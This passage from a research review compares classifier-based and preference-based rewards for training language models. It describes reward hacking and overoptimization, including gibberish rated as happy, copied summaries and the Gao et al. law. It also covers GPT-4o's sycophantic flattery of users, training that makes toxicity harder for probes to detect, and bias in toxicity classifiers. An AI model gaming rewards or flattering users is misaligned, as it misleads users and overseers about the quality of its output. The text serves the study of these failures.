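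Their explanation is that a detailed ranking learned from Reddit votes may conflict with the ranking needed later, so the model has to unlearn it. A rough division into good and bad leaves less to unlearn, and an experiment with synthetic data supported this. The explanation applies to a model that will be trained further on the real goal, and it gives little guidance on which labels are best for that final step.

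### Turning comparisons into class labels

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) tested whether the Bradley–Terry loss is needed in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They split up the pairs in a set of comparisons, putting every winning response in one class and every losing response in the other. They then trained an ordinary classifier to predict the class of a single response and used its log-odds as the reward.

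The argument for this rests on what they call order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, they require only that the two rank any pair of outputs in the same order:

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

A reward with this property picks the right output from any set of candidates, even if its scores have the wrong scale. A classifier can have this property without training on pairs. If it puts the winner in the winning class and the loser in the losing class, it orders them correctly, so it can get a pair wrong only if it misclassifies at least one of the two responses. Its error rate on pairs is therefore at most the sum of its error rates on winners and losers.

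Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each reward model chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt. The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry models, and this held with 5,000 to 40,000 labels. As the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, the classifiers lost less accuracy, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

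An existing reward model (the gold reward), rather than people, made the comparisons and also judged the results. To imitate human error, the researchers made the chance of a correct choice rise with the gap between the two gold scores, using the same sigmoid as the Bradley–Terry model. This makes the outcome more surprising, because the Bradley–Terry models often did worse than the classifiers under conditions that matched their own assumptions. The most likely reason is that the classifiers handled limited, noisy data better. The reward models being compared were all small and used fixed numerical summaries of the text, so the results might differ for a fully trained language model.

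Order consistency is also a weaker guarantee for reinforcement learning than for choosing among candidates. Suppose three outputs start out equally probable and have scores of 1, 2 and 3. Changing the 3 to a 30 doesn't change their order, so best-of-N picks the same output. But under the KL-penalized objective with β = 1, the change raises the ratio of the top output's probability to the second's in the ideal policy from 2.7 to more than a trillion.

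The class labels in this study also came from comparisons, so the experiment separates the effect of the training loss from that of the data. It shows that the loss doesn't explain why preference training works. It doesn't test whether people would have given equally good labels when judging each response alone.

### Classifiers trained on a system's own output

People did judge single conversations with Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) sets out 23 rules for Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". The researchers asked each participant to try to make the system break one rule, and then to say whether it had. They used these answers to train a 70-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a dialogue.

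This rule model is a classifier, like Perspective, but its labels came from questions written for the project about Sparrow's own dialogues. The researchers added its score to that of a preference model trained on comparisons and used the sum in reinforcement learning. Training on the preference score alone made people like the responses much more, but it also made the system break rules more often. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, and the system remained clearly more popular than the untrained version.

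A classifier can be a useful reward when its labels fit the policy and the goal. Here it even supplied something the comparisons had missed. Glaese and colleagues suggest one reason is that many of the people who chose between responses had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it. But they didn't train a rule model on comparisons, so we can't tell from Sparrow which form of label would have taught the rules better.

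More recent work trains reward models on reactions that users already leave. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier on a million replies from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a user would respond with a heart. They added its score to helpfulness and safety rewards learned from comparisons. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the policy with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the policy with none. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the absolute increase was small. The same policy's helpfulness score fell 16% below the baseline, compared with 4% for a policy with a smaller weight on hearts.

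Some methods use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two, KTO and BCO. Neither needs two responses to the same prompt. Both score each response by how far the policy has moved from its starting model on that response, then compare the score with a reference point. In KTO, the reference point is the average score of other responses in the same training batch, with negative averages set to zero. KTO therefore still makes a comparison, but with an average instead of one specific response.

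Absolute labels can also supply the zero point that comparisons do not determine. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry scores give no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response. Adding labels of good, normal or bad to the comparisons raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size. When RewardBench was included, the average fell slightly for three of the four models. Knowing whether an answer is acceptable may be valuable in itself, but the labels did little to help the models choose the better of two answers.

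### How much the text and the question matter

Askell and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of text matters. They built two pre-training sets of paired texts from Reddit, one in which people had written both texts in every pair and another in which a language model had written the worse text. The second set transferred better to the two tasks that contained model-written text, and gave mixed results on ethics tasks that contained none. A borrowed classifier trained only on people's comments or reviews has the same disadvantage as the first set.

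It also matters which outputs people compare. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, both responses in each pair came from the middle of a ranking of ten. Reward models trained on those pairs often failed to improve on the base model at all. Comparing responses to different prompts helped a great deal, because their quality differed more. Pairs drawn at random from one prompt had score gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may often have this weakness. (A simulated judge can easily compare answers to unrelated questions. People may not find it so easy.)

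In the Sparrow project, raters who judged the same dialogues agreed more when asked about specific harms than when asked about harm in general. A model that read the specific rule also detected violations better than a general safety classifier trained on the same 70% of 538 dialogues. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random violation above a random harmless dialogue, was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the classifier. The two models were also built differently, so the wording of the rules may not explain the whole gap.

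Meta's use of heart reactions as labels suggests that labelling on-policy text (or something close to it) isn't enough without asking labellers a suitable question. The labels concerned the chatbot's own replies, but users had no instructions and often left a heart when saying goodbye. The classifier predicted hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the actual rate across ten versions of the chatbot. The most heavily trained policy then said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. A comparison-based reward could have learned the same habit from the same users.

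Nobody has measured precisely how much of the advantage comes from the text and how much from the instructions, partly because the two affect each other. In the Sparrow project, participants told to try to break one particular rule produced more violations of that rule than participants told to look for any kind of harm, so the instructions also changed the text available for labelling.

The missing experiment for the 2019 sentiment result would have the same labellers mark each GPT-2 continuation as happy or not, under the same instructions, and then train a network of the same size as the reward model on those marks. The equal-text tests suggest that a policy trained on that classifier would probably come close to the one trained on comparisons. A second classifier, trained on Amazon reviews marked by the same labellers under the same instructions, would then show how much of the remaining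 difference came from the text.

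## How does a model exploit each kind of reward?

A policy exploits both kinds of reward in the same way. Training makes high-scoring text more common, whether the text deserves its score or the scorer overrates it. A fixed classifier tends to give wrong scores to text unlike its training data. A learned reward model has the same weakness, and it also learns the labellers' mistakes. The update rule alone is enough to push the policy towards the scorer's errors, without any intention on the policy's part.

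### Why high test accuracy doesn't prevent it

A scorer learns from one collection of text. This training tends to make its errors small on similar text, but doesn't reduce its errors on text unlike that collection. This hardly matters at first, while the policy's writing has changed little. But each update shifts the policy towards whatever scored well, and eventually it may write kinds of text that the scorer never saw. An error that affected one output in ten thousand at the start can then affect most of them.

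*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar et al., 2022) describes three ways bad text can get a high score. Labellers may keep making the same mistake, such as marking every long paragraph in a negotiation as effective. The labelled sample may contain a coincidence, as when every translation with the phrase "united nations" happens to be good. Or the sample may leave out some kind of text, so that the score for that kind is more or less arbitrary. Any of these can happen with class labels, ratings or comparisons.

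One experiment tested the effect of a repeated labelling mistake using Sudoku, where a program can check whether a grid is valid. A small network read the first part of a grid and filled in the remaining cells. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. The classifier had learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid, but 500 of the "valid" labels were wrong. All 500 mislabelled grids ended in a 7, and no other grid in the training set did.

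On new grids from the same source, the classifier was right 99.3% of the time, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. Soon after reinforcement learning began, around 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A network trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The wrong labels made up only 0.05% of the data, so they barely affected the classifier's accuracy, but they largely determined what the policy learned.

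A coincidence in the data caused a similar problem even though every label was correct. In another set of grids, 99.9% of the invalid ones had a repeated number among the last nine cells. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy, and the policy learned to avoid repeats in those cells. About 93% of its grids without such repeats were still invalid, yet these invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.98. The same thing happened with real translations, where the reward came from errors that experts had marked. An ellipsis earned nearly the maximum reward, and the policy ended up putting one in more than three quarters of its translations.

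### How one rare text can take over

The formula for the ideal policy, π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β), shows how much damage a single overrated text can do. Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations: an ordinary sentence, a cheerful one, and some nonsense that the scorer badly overrates.

| Continuation | Starting probability | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
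| Ordinary sentence | 0.9 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| Cheerful sentence | 0.0999 | 2 | 4% | 22% |
| Overrated nonsense | 0.0001 | 12 | 91% | 3% |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by e^0, e^2 and e^12, which are 1, 7.4 and about 163,000. The products are 0.90, 0.74 and 16.3, and dividing each by their total of 17.9 gives the shares in the table. At β = 2, the exponents are half as large, so the nonsense's starting probability is multiplied by only 403 and its share falls to 3%.

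The designers wanted the cheerful sentence. Its reward is well above the starting model's average, but at β = 1 its frequency falls from 10% before training to 4% as the nonsense replaces it.

The policy at β = 1 is about 8.1 nats from the starting model, less than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their sentiment task. A 10-nat limit therefore wouldn't exclude an overrated text with a starting probability of one in ten thousand.

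A reward between 0 and 1 limits how much the model can gain from nonsense. Suppose the three rewards are log-odds and the designers convert them to probabilities. They become 0.5, 0.88 and 0.999994, so the nonsense earns only 0.12 more than the cheerful sentence, instead of 10 more. At β = 1, the nonsense's share stays below 0.02%. At β = 0.1, the cheerful sentence gets 83% and the nonsense about 0.3%. But at β = 0.01, the nonsense dominates again, with more than 99%.

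A bound therefore protects the policy only if the KL penalty is large enough and good text already scores near the top of the scale. It also helps little when bad text is much easier to produce than good text. The Sudoku reward had the same bound and still failed, because ending a grid in 7 is far easier than solving it.

### Gibberish that a classifier rated as happy

Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a policy trained on the review classifier's log-odds without a KL penalty. The prompts were three unrelated pieces of fiction, including one about a woman in love and another about a man who might have survived an exploding aircraft. The policy continued all three with the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% predicted probability of a positive review.

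They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. The policy then wrote somewhat more varied gibberish, much of it including the words "Love this ride instantly", and got about the same score. Words like "love" and "easily" are common in happy product reviews, which is presumably why the classifier scored them highly. Its training data consisted of reviews that people had actually written, so it never had to learn that a pile of such words isn't a review.

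The gibberish earned about 5 points more on the log-odds scale than a sentence the classifier scores as 95% likely to be positive, but it would have earned only 0.05 more on a probability scale.

A KL penalty easily rules out text this strange. If a policy always writes one fixed string, its divergence from the starting model is minus the logarithm of the string's probability under that model. If each of the 24 tokens had a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence would be 166 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 16.6, about twice the reward of 8. Fluent text that the scorer overrates incurs a much smaller penalty.

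### Why exploits of toxicity classifiers are hard to find

There is much less direct evidence about toxicity classifiers. In one published example, Scalena and colleagues trained Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, using a hate-speech detector as the reward. They then measured toxicity with Perspective, a separate system. The rate of toxic completions fell from 0.10 to 0.08.

In one example, the prompt is a racist remark about people's looks and voices. Before training, Falcon answered with abuse that scored 0.88. After training, its answer scored 0.32. It called the remark a "remarkable piece of prose" by "a fan of Stan Dickens", said that we are all brothers and sisters, and added that an ugly nose doesn't matter much.

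Scalena and colleagues present the reply as a success, and it is certainly less abusive. But it compliments the author of a racist remark, repeats part of the insult, and barely makes sense. A hate-speech detector trained to recognise hostility is unlikely to penalise any of those faults. A version of Falcon trained instead on written replies to hate speech called the remark offensive and explained why, and its reply scored 0.13. One example can't show how often reinforcement learning produced replies like the odd one, but an exploit of such a detector would probably look like this, with friendly words in place of an answer.

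Other detoxification experiments were less likely to reveal an exploit, because Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, for instance, the main result was the highest Perspective score among 25 continuations of each prompt. If the policy had found toxic phrases that Perspective wrongly scores as harmless, both the reward and the reported result would have improved. Wu and colleagues also used Perspective for both purposes, but they measured fluency as well, which would reveal gibberish but not fluent toxic text that Perspective misses.

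The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), researchers used Perspective scores to filter training data, label examples for new toxicity classifiers, and then grade the resulting systems, so an error in Perspective would go unnoticed at every stage.

Such errors are likely on model-written text. Perspective was trained on online comments, including comments on *New York Times* articles and Wikipedia. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) argues that Perspective's scores are unlikely to mean much for generated text that differs a lot from those comments in length, topic or style. Training can change a policy's text in all of these respects. The lack of reported exploits is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

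*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a model on preferences from a toxicity classifier, using Direct Preference Optimization rather than reinforcement learning. The toxicity rate fell from 0.23 to 0.11, but toxicity also became harder to detect with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes that had played no part in training scored an AUC of 0.87 afterwards, and newly trained ones only 0.77. When probes replaced the text classifier in training, the toxicity rate fell less, to 0.14 or 0.15, but toxicity remained easier to detect. The result shows that training on a score for the text can make another check less reliable, though it doesn't show that the model fooled the text classifier.

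### A reward model that came to prefer worse summaries

Learned reward models fail in much the same way. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model for Reddit summaries. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the ones the original posters had written.

With light training, the summaries improved. With more training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, so a higher score predicted a worse summary. Training past the point where a higher reward means better output is called overoptimization.

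The paper includes samples from a policy about 250 nats away from its starting model, compared with 14 to 18 nats for the policies used for the main results. The summary of a post about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" In nearly all the samples, somebody acts "stubbornly", this has a "negatively effecting" influence on something, and the summary ends by begging for help, usually with "pls halp". The summaries still give the rough gist of each post, whereas the gibberish that the review classifier rewarded had nothing to do with its prompts. That could be because the reward model had learned to compare a summary with its post, while the classifier had only learned to recognise praise.

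The begging probably arose because many Reddit posts ask for advice and good summaries of them often end with a question. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where a request for advice is out of place. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher only 34% of the time, whereas the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so 75% of the time. The smaller model had apparently learned to reward requests for advice even where they don't fit. The exploited reward model was an earlier one of the same size, so it probably had this bias too.

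Some biases do not shrink as the reward model gets larger. The larger model was worse at rejecting a summary that was just the post's title written twice, and its scores favoured longer summaries too much. When labellers improved a summary by making it longer, the model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, the same rate at which other labellers preferred it. For improvements that shortened the summary, the model's rate fell to about two thirds, compared with 76% for people.

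### A law for overoptimization

Tracing such a curve in detail would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this model's scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. In each pair of answers from the starting policy, they always labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred.

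The researchers made 100,000 comparisons in this way and held out a tenth for testing. On the rest, they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against those models. Because the gold reward could easily score any answer, they could track true quality throughout training.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted this formula:

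R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. α is the value of R when d is 1, and β determines how quickly further training stops paying off. (This β is unrelated to the size of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of these runs.)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives the following values:

| d | KL divergence in nats | Gold reward |
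|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, or 0.5 − 0.5 log d with these numbers. It reaches zero when log d is 1, so the peak is at d ≈ 2.72, where R is 2.72 × (1 − 0.5), or about 1.36. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, and R is at least 1.3 for any divergence from 4 to 12 nats. By 55 nats the gains are gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

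In general, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α, so a model could be trained against them considerably further before reaching the peak. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

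The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between the two scores was also about the same. Pang and colleagues cite work on traffic control, a video game and other simulated tasks in which more capable agents exploited a flawed reward more. Two policy sizes are too few to show that language models are an exception.

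Noise in the reward model can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance. Each extra point of score then brings 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, points of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

The gold reward falls only if the relation between the two scores changes as the policy's text changes. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They think failures on unfamiliar text cause most of the decline.

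They add that their policies weren't capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and that the law may not hold for systems that are. The law also describes a single round of training, with no new labels added during it.

### When the labellers reward the wrong thing

In this simulation the gold reward is right by definition, so the law measures only how badly a reward model predicts its labeller. Human labellers can also choose something other than what the designers want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their set-up, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A more accurate reward model doesn't fix this, because it also predicts the labellers' mistakes more accurately.

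In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers using 60,000 human comparisons of summaries. The summarizers learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries straight from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

Copying does usually keep a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves. The copying policies made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but were told nothing about copying, so preferring copied sentences was partly reasonable.

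Ziegler and colleagues doubted that accuracy alone explained the labellers' preferences. Labellers also strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, and even slightly preferred them to the trained policies' output. Recognising a copied sentence is quicker than checking a paraphrase, so labellers who mainly looked for copying could work faster. The researchers didn't notice this in time, partly because collecting labels during training made quality control harder.

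The labellers' choices weren't all careless. The later project by Stiennon and colleagues found that some of the reference summaries were poor, so labellers were right to reject them. The reward model correctly learned that labellers liked copied sentences, and the policy learned to produce them.

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

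OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. An earlier company statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

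People who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up probably did like it at that moment. A reward model could have predicted their reactions perfectly and still led to the same behaviour. The error was in treating momentary approval as a sign that the answer was good for them.

OpenAI's tests before release had a similar blind spot to the detoxification studies. In a small user trial, the new version did well on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI hasn't said how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, so the thumbs-up reward may not have been the main cause.

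A controlled experiment shows how an extra reward can undermine the main one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems, giving one point for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, one model replied only "1", but the correct answer is 4. A short guess always earns the length point, while a worked solution often runs too long and may still be wrong.

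A 4-billion-parameter model solved 22% of problems within four attempts when the researchers added the rewards for correctness and brevity together, and 58% when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. Both rewards were fixed checks that measured exactly what they were meant to, so the problem was entirely in how the researchers combined them. OpenAI's account is consistent with this kind of failure, in which users' approval would have been the easier reward to earn.

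### Where the error lies, and which reward fails first

One way to find the source of an exploit is to show the high-scoring text to the people whose labels trained the scorer. Amazon reviewers would not take "flowed instantly easily easily easily" for a happy review, and Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rejected the summaries containing pleas for help. In both cases the scorer wrongly predicted the labellers' judgments, and more labels on that sort of text should reduce the error. The copied summaries and the flattering answers would pass this test, because labellers and users liked them. Correcting those requires changing the instructions, the judges or the question.

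A borrowed classifier can also pass this test and still reward the wrong text, because people labelled its training data for a different task. This happened with the line of fiction that sounded like a hotel review.

A borrowed classifier seems likely to fail sooner, usually, than a reward model trained on the policy's own text, because the policy starts out further from the text the classifier learned from. But a strong classifier might well fail later than a small reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons. No published experiment appears to have measured this under matched conditions. Ziegler and colleagues had people compare the two rewards at only one point in training. Stiennon and colleagues varied the amount of optimization, but they compared their reward models with ROUGE, not with a classifier.

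A fair test would start from one language model and one goal. It would train one policy against a fixed classifier and another against a reward model of the same size, then have people rate both policies at several KL divergences from the starting model. If Gao and colleagues' formula fitted both curves of human ratings, the reward with the higher ratio of α to β could be optimized further before those ratings began to fall.

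## How much of the intended goal does each reward cover?

A toxicity score covers one kind of fault, and it also penalises some harmless text. Human comparisons can cover much more of a goal, because a labeller can consider anything in a text, including whether it is useful or true. But comparisons cover only what labellers notice, are instructed to weigh and can check. The resulting score also does not show which qualities produced it.

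### What a toxicity score measures

Jigsaw, which built Perspective API, calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Measuring this makes sense for a newspaper's comment section, but it is a much narrower goal than most developers have for a chatbot.

The labels behind the score follow a looser rule than the definition. *Bye Bye Perspective API* points out that a comment has to meet both conditions to fit the definition, but annotators could call it toxic if it met either one. They could label a rude joke toxic even if it kept everybody talking, although it wouldn't fit the definition. As evidence that the two conditions may not go together, the paper cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there.

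Perspective scores text without its context, so an insult gets the same score whether a stranger shouts it, a friend says it as a joke, or someone quotes it to condemn it. It also scores only the first 501 characters of each input (about 85 words), a limit the published documentation doesn't mention. The limit doesn't affect a 20-token continuation, but in a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs, everything after the first paragraph could be abusive without changing the reward.

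*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that Perspective's score is meant to reflect how likely a text is to be toxic, so a higher score doesn't mean worse toxicity. A reward of 1 minus the score can therefore penalise a mild but unmistakable insult more than a veiled threat.

Perspective misses a good deal even within toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites other studies in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and systematically missed hate speech that relies on background knowledge. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a benchmark of toxic language that such tools tend to overlook and found serious weaknesses in several categories.

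Other harms fall outside the definition of toxicity. A polite answer can recommend a dangerous drug dose, invent a court case or help somebody plan a burglary. Welbl and colleagues also mention harmful stereotypes and biases that show up only across many samples, such as when a model makes every surgeon in its stories a man.

Training on a toxicity score can't remove harms that the score doesn't detect, because only differences in score change what the ideal policy favours. Suppose a model can give two equally polite answers to a question about cleaning a bathroom, and one recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a poisonous gas. If both answers have a toxicity score of 0.02, training doesn't change how probable the dangerous one is relative to the safe one. The reward does damage, however, where it scores harmless text as toxic.

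### What happens to harmless text with a high toxicity score

In Jigsaw's early tests, sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because they named an identity. Suppose a harmless sentence about a gay neighbour has a toxicity score of 0.60, and the same sentence without the word "gay" scores 0.05. The rewards are then 0.40 and 0.95. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy makes the first sentence about 245 (e^5.5) times rarer relative to the second.

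The KL penalty gives almost no protection against a policy dropping a whole group of people from its writing. Even a penalty strong enough to exclude gibberish can still allow this. If sentences that mention the group make up 2% of the starting model's output, and the policy stops writing them but changes nothing else, its divergence from the starting model is −log 0.98, or 0.02 nats, a tiny part of the 18 nats that Faal and colleagues allowed.

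Two 2021 studies measured side effects of this kind. Neither used reinforcement learning, so they are evidence about toxicity classifiers rather than about training against one. Their methods included training a model only on text that a classifier accepts, steering a model with a classifier while it writes, and generating several outputs and keeping the least toxic, which is best-of-N sampling with a toxicity score as the reward.

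Welbl and colleagues applied all three methods to a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, then had at least three people rate each of 300 outputs per version. The raters agreed that detoxification worked, and their average ratings were roughly in line with Perspective's. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic to be harmless. In the version trained on the most heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would probably have removed more harmless text than toxic text.

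The researchers also compared prompts from tweets in African-American English with prompts from tweets in what linguists call White-aligned English. The Perspective columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The other two columns give the average human rating, from 0 for harmless to 1 for toxic.

| Model | Perspective, African-American English | Perspective, White-aligned English | Human raters, African-American English | Human raters, White-aligned English |
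|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Trained on the most filtered text | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the model's outputs as clearly more toxic after prompts in African-American English. Human raters found no real difference, but with 100 samples per group they could have missed a small one.

Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for text about some groups than others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The filtered versions did worse on both, but the loss rose more for actresses. It also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans.

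Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger gaps. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on tweets that Perspective rated as non-toxic. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 before detoxification to almost 400 at its strongest setting. Because that setting is extreme, the 400 is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

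Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared each detoxified model's continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2. Every detoxified model was more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trace these failures to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness. And because a lot of abuse is aimed at minorities, the words for those minorities appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the words themselves as signs of toxicity. (The first problem isn't specific to classifiers. A labeller who finds a dialect rude will presumably also choose against it in a comparison.)

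This kind of damage can be hard to see in the average loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on an n-token text by at most −(ln ε)/n. Suppose a filter rejects each text about actresses with a probability of 99%. The filtered model would almost never write about an actress, but its loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, which would be easy to overlook.

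Sentiment classifiers make similar mistakes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used one to check how their models wrote about different religions. One model described an atheist who was sceptical of dogma and based his ethics on reason and observation. The description scored close to zero, the least favourable end of the scale, apparently because words like "skeptical" and "critical" are negative in film reviews.

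### A toxicity reward built to avoid these errors

A better classifier can reduce false positives. Faal and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning, gave their classifier extra training in recognising mentions of identity. This raised the share of toxic comments it caught from 71% to 90%, and the share of flagged comments that were toxic from 83% to 89%.

They then trained GPT-2 against this classifier and tested it on the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people from various groups. The toxicity columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 20 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective.

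| Subject of the prompt | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 2.2% | 71 | 78 |
| Men | 43% | 2.0% | 73 | 76 |
| African Americans | 45% | 1.8% | 83 | 78 |
| European Americans | 37% | 1.8% | 84 | 83 |
| Religion | 45% | 2.0% | 71 | 95 |

Toxicity fell to about the same low level for every group here, and the writing stayed about as predictable as before, except on religion. The reward clearly worked for its narrow purpose. It's less clear how much the identity training contributed, because Faal and colleagues didn't train a second policy against the ordinary classifier. Perspective's errors also affect the toxicity columns, and a low score doesn't show that the model said anything sensible about the group.

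Faal and colleagues planned to build a reward from human preferences next, and to investigate the human bias that would come with it.

### What comparisons covered in InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT was a test of how much of the intended goal a preference reward could cover. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that labellers had written, then trained it against a reward model fitted to labellers' rankings of four to nine responses. The prompts ranged from story writing to summarization and questions about code.

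A single preference score contributed to improvements that no toxicity classifier could have rewarded. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs. On tasks that required them to use only the information in the prompt, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of this improvement came from imitating the labellers' answers rather than from the comparisons.

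Toxicity improved much less. The researchers had the models continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings from the web, and scored the results with Perspective. They tried this with no instruction, with an instruction to be "polite, respectful, and unbiased", and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the models with 175 billion parameters:

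| Instruction | GPT-3 | Trained only to imitate labellers' answers | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

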